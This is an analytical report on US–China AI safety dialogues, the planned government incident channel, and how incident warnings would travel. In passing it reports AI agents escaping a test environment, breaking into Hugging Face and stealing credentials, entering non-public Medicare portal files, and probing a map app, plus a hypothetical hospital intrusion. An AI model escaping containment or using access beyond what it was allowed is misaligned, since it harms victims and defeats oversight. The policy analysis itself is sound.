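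Suppose an American engineer tells a Chinese colleague that the agent in the Shanghai hospital "acted autonomously". The engineer may mean only that nobody ordered it to enter the network, but the colleague might think that it made its own plan and will change it when defenders get in its way. The hospital can be fairly safe by blocking a few addresses if the agent is repeating a fixed set of steps, but it might have to disconnect its whole network if the agent adapts. A caller could avoid the disputed word by describing what the agent did, what instructions it had, and whether it changed its behaviour when someone tried to stop it.

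The teams also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the Brookings China center, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that it would come soon, or at all. Dong attributed the gap partly to a Chinese tradition of treating knowledge as something that people accumulate through experience and never complete. She also attributed it to Chinese start-ups' need to earn money quickly, which leads them to concentrate on applications. Lu Chuanying, a cyberspace specialist on the Chinese team, said he personally did not expect current methods to produce AGI. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this among themselves.

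Such a disagreement could slow a warning. An expert who thinks today's systems are fairly limited may suspect that a human attacker caused an incident that an American attributes to a runaway agent. The gap may have narrowed since January 2025. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, points out that the heads of Google DeepMind and of Chinese developers have recently spoken publicly about preparing for AGI. Xiao names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Tang Jie of Z.ai.

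### The dialogue that met in Thailand

In May 2024, while officials from both governments were holding their first AI talks in Geneva, a group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He and a former senior US official spoke to DefenseScoop beforehand, on condition that it publish nothing until the meeting ended. The article does not name the organisation that convened the group.

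The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private mediation organisation in Geneva, most likely convened the group, at least for its earlier work. Shanahan said that when he joined in about 2020, the participants were writing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft that Chinese, American and other experts produced during two years of meetings convened by HD. In Thailand, the Americans meant to finish a set of standards for testing military AI. That December, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a white paper on the same subject. It appears in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An organisation called INHR hosts the full text.

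The two documents describe their participants and aims in almost the same words, which suggests a common origin. But neither mentions Thailand, and CNAS does not name HD as the convener, so the link is an inference. HD may have handed the work over to others by 2024.

The Thailand group is probably separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. It included people from other countries and was writing a code and then testing standards, while the Brookings–Tsinghua teams were bilateral and compiling glossaries. The dates do not rule out a connection, because Brookings and CISS held two rounds between February 2024 and January 2025, and either could have taken place in May. CISS works with both Brookings and HD, and held separate meetings with them on the same day in Geneva in June 2026, so some Chinese experts may attend both groups' meetings.

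According to the former official, the Chinese participants wanted to begin with broad principles. The Americans used case studies and a role-play about an accidental killing to show that a military could not rely on principles to decide what to do when a weapon failed. Shanahan recalled that where the Americans would say "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform", and that the two sides talked past each other until they wrote down their definitions.

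They then moved from definitions to test and evaluation, in which a military checks that a system does what it should, before it enters service and while it is in use. The white paper lists 22 practices. It recommends testing AI in conditions as close as possible to real operations and continuing to test it throughout its service. Test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, particularly in strategic command systems. Governments should share lessons about testing and incidents, and consider setting standards for investigating "high consequence incidents".

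The last proposal matters most after an accident. The former official thought neither China nor the United States was likely to let the other's investigators examine its military accidents. The group therefore looked for standards that each country could follow in its own investigation, so that the other could trust it to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had repaired it. If both governments had adopted such standards, a country that blamed an accident on a malfunction could point to an investigation whose rules it had accepted beforehand. The white paper recommends only that the governments consider the idea. An investigation would take weeks or months, so it would help relations after a crisis more than decisions in its first hours.

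In one uncomfortable discussion about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked whether he really found a 25% risk of an accident acceptable, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The former official was not sure that the participant was joking. Participants who return after such a conversation probably know each other fairly well, though they may not trust each other more.

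The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and was due to meet them again afterwards. The officials came from the policy and emerging technology offices, which would need to know about an accident involving military AI. The former official also described a more casual route, in which retired officials tell their old colleagues over a beer what the group is working on. A warning from a Chinese participant could reach the US government by either route. The routine depends on who is in office, though, and the group's contacts may have left since a new administration took over in January 2025. Neither participant has described what Chinese members do when they get home. The former official could say only that he or she hoped they also briefed their government.

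### Where the companies come in

These dialogues are strongest on military affairs, but an AI incident may well begin in a private laboratory. Developers have reason to keep their staff away from track-two meetings. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that a company may fear that its employees will reveal its internal progress. Governments have a similar fear about national capabilities, and both worry that sharing some safety techniques would help rivals build more useful systems. Guest and Williams recommend topics that avoid these problems, such as how to organise safety tests, which red lines to draw, and how accidents might happen in general.

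That advice suits a planned meeting better than an emergency. An engineer who reports that a model has escaped its test environment also reveals that the model can escape. The company would most want to protect the details that would help the other side most, such as how the model got out and what it can do next.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. Leading Chinese AI companies did not take part, so any contacts that have lasted would connect an American AI company to a Chinese university more easily than to a Chinese AI company.

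The National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China–US Green Fund, covering semiconductors, wireless networks and AI. At the eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, the participants agreed that both countries should set up a high-level dialogue among "leading labs and AI safety experts" on loss of control over AI, protected from disputes between the governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025). They also wanted contact points that would survive changes of government, and an agreement that neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.

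None of the eight Americans or 16 Chinese on the delegation lists worked for a leading AI developer. The group included investors, professors, trade association staff and an insurance executive, so it could not itself hold the conversation it was recommending. Its leaders were well connected, though. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, headed the American delegation, which included Paul Triolo. Xiao Qian was on the Chinese side.

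The participants noted that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) poses a translation problem because it can mean both "safety" and "security". In English, an AI safety problem usually means an accident, while a security problem suggests an attacker. A hurried translation of a warning could lose that distinction, which may be the most important information in the message.

Individuals also make contact outside standing dialogues. In April 2026, three Americans, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control of AI. They describe the visit in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the White House's National Security Council staff. Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Elmgren has worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the proposal for a communication channel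 on AI incidents.

They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting signs of loss of control before a crisis develops. The visitors concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue. Their account does not name the people they met or describe the Chinese reaction in detail, so it is hard to tell how many of these contacts would answer an urgent message. They planned to return for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

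### Did the dialogues put AI on the leaders' agenda?

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without track-two dialogues. The participant argued that AI is complicated and that officials hesitate to recommend a subject to their leaders until they are comfortable with it. Unofficial experts had spent years making officials on both sides comfortable with AI.

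Each step of that argument is plausible. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years by then and reported to their governments, and the Thailand group's American members talked to former colleagues. Edelman said that officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders for both.

There is no independent evidence that the dialogues led the presidents to discuss AI. The public case rests on participants' statements and the order of events, and no serving official or published government record appears to confirm it. The presidents might well have discussed AI even if no unofficial expert had briefed them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, Biden had signed an executive order on AI at the end of October, and Chinese and American officials had both attended the British government's AI Safety Summit two weeks before the presidents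 met.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said with pride that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already agreed on this principle, and the teams had published it that April. But human control had been American policy since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Washington did not need the dialogue to get the idea. The unofficial talks may have mattered more in showing each government that the other would accept it. Forrest, the donor, went further than Kahl and seemed to credit the published glossary with the agreement, although comparing definitions is much less than persuading two presidents to make a commitment.

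Participants can honestly overrate their influence. They remember their own briefings but do not see the intelligence reports, the advice of other experts or the arguments inside the government. An official who thanks them for a useful memo may already have made up his mind. People are also more likely to recall an idea that a government took up than the many it ignored, and success helps to raise money and attract colleagues. Hass, who has heard scepticism about track two both in and out of government, described the dialogue's progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. He called the official talks that followed the 2023 summit "shambolic" because the two sides came with different expectations. Even if unofficial experts had prepared the subject well enough to put it before the two presidents, they had not prepared the officials who then had to discuss it.

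The dialogues probably made it somewhat easier for both governments to take up the subject of AI, though outsiders cannot measure by how much. Even a large effect would be little evidence that the dialogues could help in a crisis, because the experts had four years to make their case and a crisis would allow far less time.

### How the dialogues compare

The table includes IDAIS for comparison. The entries on access and technical knowledge are judgements based on who took part and what participants have said about their contacts.

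| Dialogue | Participants | Access to officials | Technical knowledge | Frequency | Last known meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Senior AI scientists, some governance experts and executives | Good in China, unclear in the United States | Very high | Five meetings in two and a half years | London, April 2026 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Former officials, security scholars, some technical and company staff | Good on both sides; reports to governments and official observers | Moderate, and rising | About two rounds a year | Munich, February 2026; smaller meeting in Geneva, June 2026 |
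| Thailand group | Former officials, military and legal experts, academics from several countries | Good at the Pentagon in 2024; unclear in China | High on weapons testing, unclear on the newest commercial models | Unknown | Thailand, May 2024; white paper in December 2024 |
| Digital economy | Former officials, investors, academics, trade associations | Moderate, through well-connected members | Moderate; no staff from leading AI developers | Roughly yearly | Beijing, October 2025 |
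| Companies and Chinese experts | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; Chinese academics and state-backed experts | Unclear | High | Two reported meetings | Geneva, October 2023 |
| Loss-of-control visit | Three American specialists; Chinese researchers, officials and industry staff | Some on both sides, through former posts and private meetings | High for a small group | One visit, with a return planned | Shanghai and Beijing, April 2026 |

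## The government talks, from Geneva in 2024 to the incident channel of 2026

The idea of an emergency line for AI is older than the official talks. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Beijing and Washington needed one, according to the Los Angeles Times. The presidents authorised their officials to start talking. The governments agreed to set up the incident channel nearly three years later, and neither appears to have announced that it is open.

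### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side in Geneva. China gave the lead to the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator played supporting roles. These details come from *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

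The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wanted Washington to loosen its limits on technology exports and suggested joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published a month later. They also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in making AI rules, while American officials were putting most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

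Washington publicly called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Each government also put its main complaint on record. The United States objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and China objected to restrictions on its AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, common project or set of rules.

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account. They said the Americans came with a large delegation and high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center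 of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate change. A diplomat responsible for the whole relationship would naturally raise export controls. Geopolitechs also describes the tone as fairly positive and says it was unsurprising that a first meeting had only "set the table" for later ones.

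The contrast between experts and diplomats is probably too simple, because China's technical agencies attended and the American leaders came from national security posts. Published accounts also differ on the main subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but the agencies that Geopolitechs lists include neither the Pentagon nor China's defence ministry. The two sides differed more clearly in purpose than in expertise. The Americans wanted to discuss dangers separately from the rivalry, which the Chinese did not think was possible.

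American officials also disagree about why the Chinese seemed unworried. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought they found loss of control "a bit abstract" because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. A few serious incidents might be enough to change Chinese minds if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, the indifference was partly a bargaining position that Beijing could adopt again.

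The two governments agreed to hold a second round, according to the title of an earlier Geopolitechs article, but it never took place under Biden. Neither side seems to have explained why. The first round had given each little of what it wanted, and an American presidential election was less than six months away. The US was still interested at first. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said he wanted the dialogue to continue and suggested comparing how the two countries align advanced AI systems with human values.

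### Lima, and a year without talks

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima in November 2024. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

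The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, though people often summarise it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Both militaries can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise the person who decides, and a mistake at that stage could mislead a human who remains fully in control.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already had its own reasons to keep people in charge, so the negotiators only had to settle when and where to say so. That made the understanding easy to reach but left little to build on. The understanding created no way to check compliance, and it named nobody one government could call if it feared an AI system had caused a false alarm in the other.

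During the transition, Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He recalled that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". Over the following year, the two governments' dealings on AI mostly concerned chips and computing power rather than the dangers of AI. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams kept discussing those dangers unofficially, meeting in Munich and Dubai in 2025.

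### From Mythos to the September agreement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, to help them strengthen their defences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank.

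Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. The discussions took place before Trump's state visit to China in May. Shortly before the visit, a senior American official said the form of such a channel was "yet to be determined".

China welcomed Trump in Beijing on 14 May, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. Five days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said much the same on television. Bessent spoke of a protocol on non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but said rivals could not easily agree on them.

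The new talks began in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. The Chinese Commerce Ministry later described the AI discussion as the first held under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The agenda also included tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

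The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats and national security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. This helped because He and Bessent met often and had their leaders' confidence. It also meant that the same officials would discuss AI accidents and trade disputes, sometimes on the same day.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met, which suggests that the negotiators had already settled the main point. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and each government published its own list of results.

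ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. It also puts the next exchange "in November", and is otherwise almost identical.

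The two texts refer to a "communication channel", which could be a telephone line, a shared mailbox or a list of officials who have each other's numbers. Newspapers soon called it a hotline, but neither text uses that word.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs the track-two dialogue on the digital economy. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the government dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they would have a direct channel for alerting each other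 to serious incidents.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

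These are two different rules. The first would require a person to take part in every military decision AI makes, including a drone's choice of route. The second covers only major operations, and a government could satisfy it by having a general approve an attack and letting machines choose the individual targets. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the same problem and adds that Washington has not said what would count as enough human involvement.

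VOA reports that neither government included the understanding in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said in its account only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and it did not mention limits on military systems. Officials could quote the Lima understanding, although it was much narrower.

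Trump said after the trip that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He did not explain what either would contain. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

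If a Chinese drone killed an American pilot, a US official could cite the Shenzhen understanding and ask whether a person had approved the attack. A Chinese official could truthfully reply that Beijing had never published such a rule. In an emergency, the understanding would be useful mainly to the two presidents, because they know what they said to each other.

### Did the November exchange take place?

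The promised dialogue was still due after the Shenzhen summit. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, described the next dialogue as set for that month. The caption writer evidently did not count the leaders' meeting as the promised dialogue.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. The article does not name the officials who confirmed this. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place. It may have happened quietly or online, or the governments may have postponed it.

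On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, part of a set of new tariffs on major trading partners, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded the next day that it reserved the right to take countermeasures. The AI meeting was due on 27 November, within the same trade mechanism. There is no evidence that the tariff plan stopped the meeting, but such conflicts can be expected when trade negotiators are also in charge of AI. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

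Contacts between the two militaries have been steadier. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) covers both meetings). They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but slowly, because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Neither government has said whether the officers or the incident channel would handle an accident with a military AI system.

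Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That would give them another chance to settle the details of the channel, or to announce that their officials had done so.

### What is known about the channel

The table shows how little the two governments had made public by early December 2026.

| Detail | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
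| Status | Both governments agreed in September to set it up | Whether it is open |
| Threshold | "Incidents" in the September texts, "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech | What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be |
| Staff | No details | Which agency answers in each country, and whether engineers work there |
| Hours | No details | Whether somebody answers at night and at weekends |
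| Message format | Alerts would be "direct" | Voice or text, which language, and which facts to include |
| Link to companies | No details | Whether developers must report incidents, to whom and how fast |
| After an alert | No details | Whether the recipient has to reply, and who may ask for help |

Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a report from a minor outlet. That wording suggests that the country whose model has failed is responsible for the warning. In the Shanghai hospital example, Washington would have to contact Beijing. But the hospital's staff might notice the intruder before the American laboratory did, and nobody has said whether Beijing could use the channel to ask whose agent it was.

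The time difference matters because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so ordinary office hours in the two cities do not overlap. A laboratory in California that discovered a problem at noon on a winter Friday would be trying to reach someone in Beijing at 4 a.m. on Saturday.

Experts have suggested answers to some of these questions. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. For that to happen, the duty officer would have to recognise such an incident, which is difficult without knowing what the affected computers do.

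Triolo also thought the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, provided both sides protected sensitive information. An American official might send a revealing warning if only a few people on the other side would handle it, but would be more reluctant if he expected it to reach Chinese developers or intelligence officers within the hour.

Australia has already had an incident of this kind. It said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As a close American ally, Australia has long-established ways of asking Washington what happened and good reasons to believe the reply. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to rely on the US–China incident channel, and neither government has mentioned a telephone number for it.

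### Chips, safety and the suspicion of a trap

Many American critics of official talks fear that Beijing would use them to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China claims to be behind, asks for allowances and gets the better deal. Officials in Washington now see China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks this way. For AI, the concession would probably be access to chips. Remler wants the administration to negotiate with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests".

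The Geneva meeting supports this fear, because the Chinese delegation brought up export controls when the Americans wanted to discuss safety. But in 2026 the Shenzhen summit went ahead even though Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. If Beijing had made access to chips a condition for talking about AI, it would have had good reason to walk out. However, China has so far agreed only to talk and to set up a channel, and neither requires it to give up much. It might well ask for chips in return if Washington wanted real limits on what Chinese laboratories can build.

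Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had reason to be suspicious, because the United States was ahead in AI and was restricting China's supply of chips, so a limit that seemed neutral might preserve the American lead. China had also declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the military use of AI that more than 50 other governments supported.

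A week before the Shenzhen summit, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It still supported dialogue to control the risks, so the complaint about exports was compatible with the talks, at least in a state newspaper just before a summit in China.

Some American proposals would strengthen Chinese suspicion that the talks are a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has written that the talks should aim for agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. Yet McGuire, like MacCarthy and Schonander, wants to keep export controls out of the talks. He believes the United States can tighten those controls and still cooperate with China on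 safety.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid bargaining. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and compare what they know about a short list of risks, including offensive hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The experts would also share their methods for testing models before release and for keeping them within safe environments. Neither country would have to adopt a method just because the other had. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach.

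The agenda would exclude chips, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on Chinese companies to stop publishing their models for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that China would see that pressure as an attempt to weaken its industry in the name of safety. To avoid another mismatch, they propose that each country send senior officials together with people who understand the technology.

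Triolo hoped for more, and thought the dialogue could set up a crisis-management mechanism, with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. They were too pessimistic about part of it, since the governments agreed on the incident channel two months later. They have been right about the red lines so far, since neither government has announced any.

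Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said shortly before the May summit that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks. Trump soon approved discussions anyway, perhaps because he did not need their support. Kyle Chan said in a report by the news agency AFP, published in The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to do so. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk just when the risks were growing.

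Others defend the talks purely for their benefit to the United States. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible answer to Americans who think only China would gain, but it might confirm to Beijing that the Americans had come to look for weaknesses.

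A narrow technical agenda is the better plan for the incident channel. An incident notification does not limit what either country may build, so there is little reason to demand chips in exchange for it. Sending one could expose a weakness, but a government may accept that risk when the alternative is being blamed for an attack. With agreements to restrict AI development, however, each side would want to verify compliance and be sure that the other gave up as much.

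Keeping the agenda narrow would be hard while trade negotiators run the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want working experts who meet often and stay out of politics, but He and Bessent are responsible for tariffs, investment and much of the wider dispute. They could approve the channel and then hand it to technical offices that keep working when a trade round collapses. Without a separation like this, either government could stop answering to protest a tariff.

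McGuire suspects that the September results are close to the most that current relations allow. Even so, they include the promise of a channel. Most of the remaining work on it is administrative, such as choosing an office, agreeing on a form and putting someone on duty at weekends. The two governments could do this without much trust in each other.

### What the channel leaves to unofficial ties

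Until the channel opens, unofficial participants may be the only people in either country who have discussed an AI accident with someone from the other side. After it opens, they will have less reason to try to deliver official warnings. A message from a government office has an authority that a professor's phone call lacks, and two versions of the same news arriving by different routes could confuse the people who have to act on it.

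Unofficial participants could be more useful in deciding what the channel is for. The governments have left "incident" undefined, while the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have spent years comparing terms and working through scenarios about AI failures. The two teams could separately decide which of 20 invented cases deserve a warning, then give both governments a list of their disagreements. The China-US Focus article predicted in 2024 that unofficial dialogues would remain the most productive place for such work. It also doubted the value of an AI hotline, given the poor record of earlier US–China crisis lines.

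Private contacts would also suit suspicions that fall below whatever threshold the governments choose. An engineer might notice, for example, that an AI agent has been sending odd requests to a server in Shanghai, but not know whether it has done any harm. Her company might not report this to Washington, and Washington might not think it serious enough for an alert. A colleague in China could perhaps find out in an hour whether anything was wrong at the other end, if both were free to discuss it.

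If the answer was alarming, they would have to raise it through the official channel quickly. The American could start with her company's lawyers and the government officials it normally deals with. Her Chinese colleague would find this harder, because Beijing has not said publicly which office will receive such warnings.

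## How a warning would get from a laboratory to the other country's leaders

For about a week in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had escaped onto the internet while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI could not have sent a warning through any channel, official or unofficial, before it found that evidence.

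### How late the news would arrive

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help cancel some stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised from this that both companies were investigating the same break-in.

OpenAI took much longer to report an agent that got into Australian health statistics. During an internal test on 18 June, the agent was looking up public spending on medicine when it found a way into non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed the agency that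 runs the portal on 10 September, about 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of 84 days, which starts from an American date and ends on an Australian one.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get in | 11–13 July, the peak of the attack | 18 June |
| The developer knows | 20 July, a week after the peak | By 12 August, about eight weeks later |
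| The developer tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September, about four weeks after that |
| The public learns of the developer's role | 21 July | Late September |

In both cases OpenAI took longer to find out about the incident than to disclose it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company still kept the Australian breach to itself for four weeks, which it said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies largely on other outlets. A company that waits for a complete account will be late in an AI crisis, when even a partial account could stop a government from guessing.

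Most participants in the US–China dialogues would probably have learned of both incidents from the news. Few IDAIS signatories work at the leading developers, and retired generals are even less likely to hear about a failed test. Participants' first chance to help would usually come after a victim had noticed an attack but before anyone had identified its source. In the Hugging Face case, that period lasted from 16 to 20 July.

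Even then, a private question could have produced the wrong answer. If a Chinese scientist had asked a friend at OpenAI on 17 July whether the intruder was one of the company's agents, the friend would probably have said no and believed it. Hugging Face, the victim, could not have corrected the friend. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind them. Similarly, the Shanghai hospital might know exactly what the intruder had done, while Chinese officials spent days wondering who had sent it.

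Chinese laboratories may be even slower to speak up. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" because they already have trouble winning trust abroad. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), which quotes Chan, also describes an incident that outsiders spotted first. In October 2026, a group of security researchers with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior" during tests of other companies' models, but said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination.

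### Did a Chinese model contain the attack?

Xiao credited an open model from China's Z.ai with helping to contain the OpenAI agent, and took this as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly.

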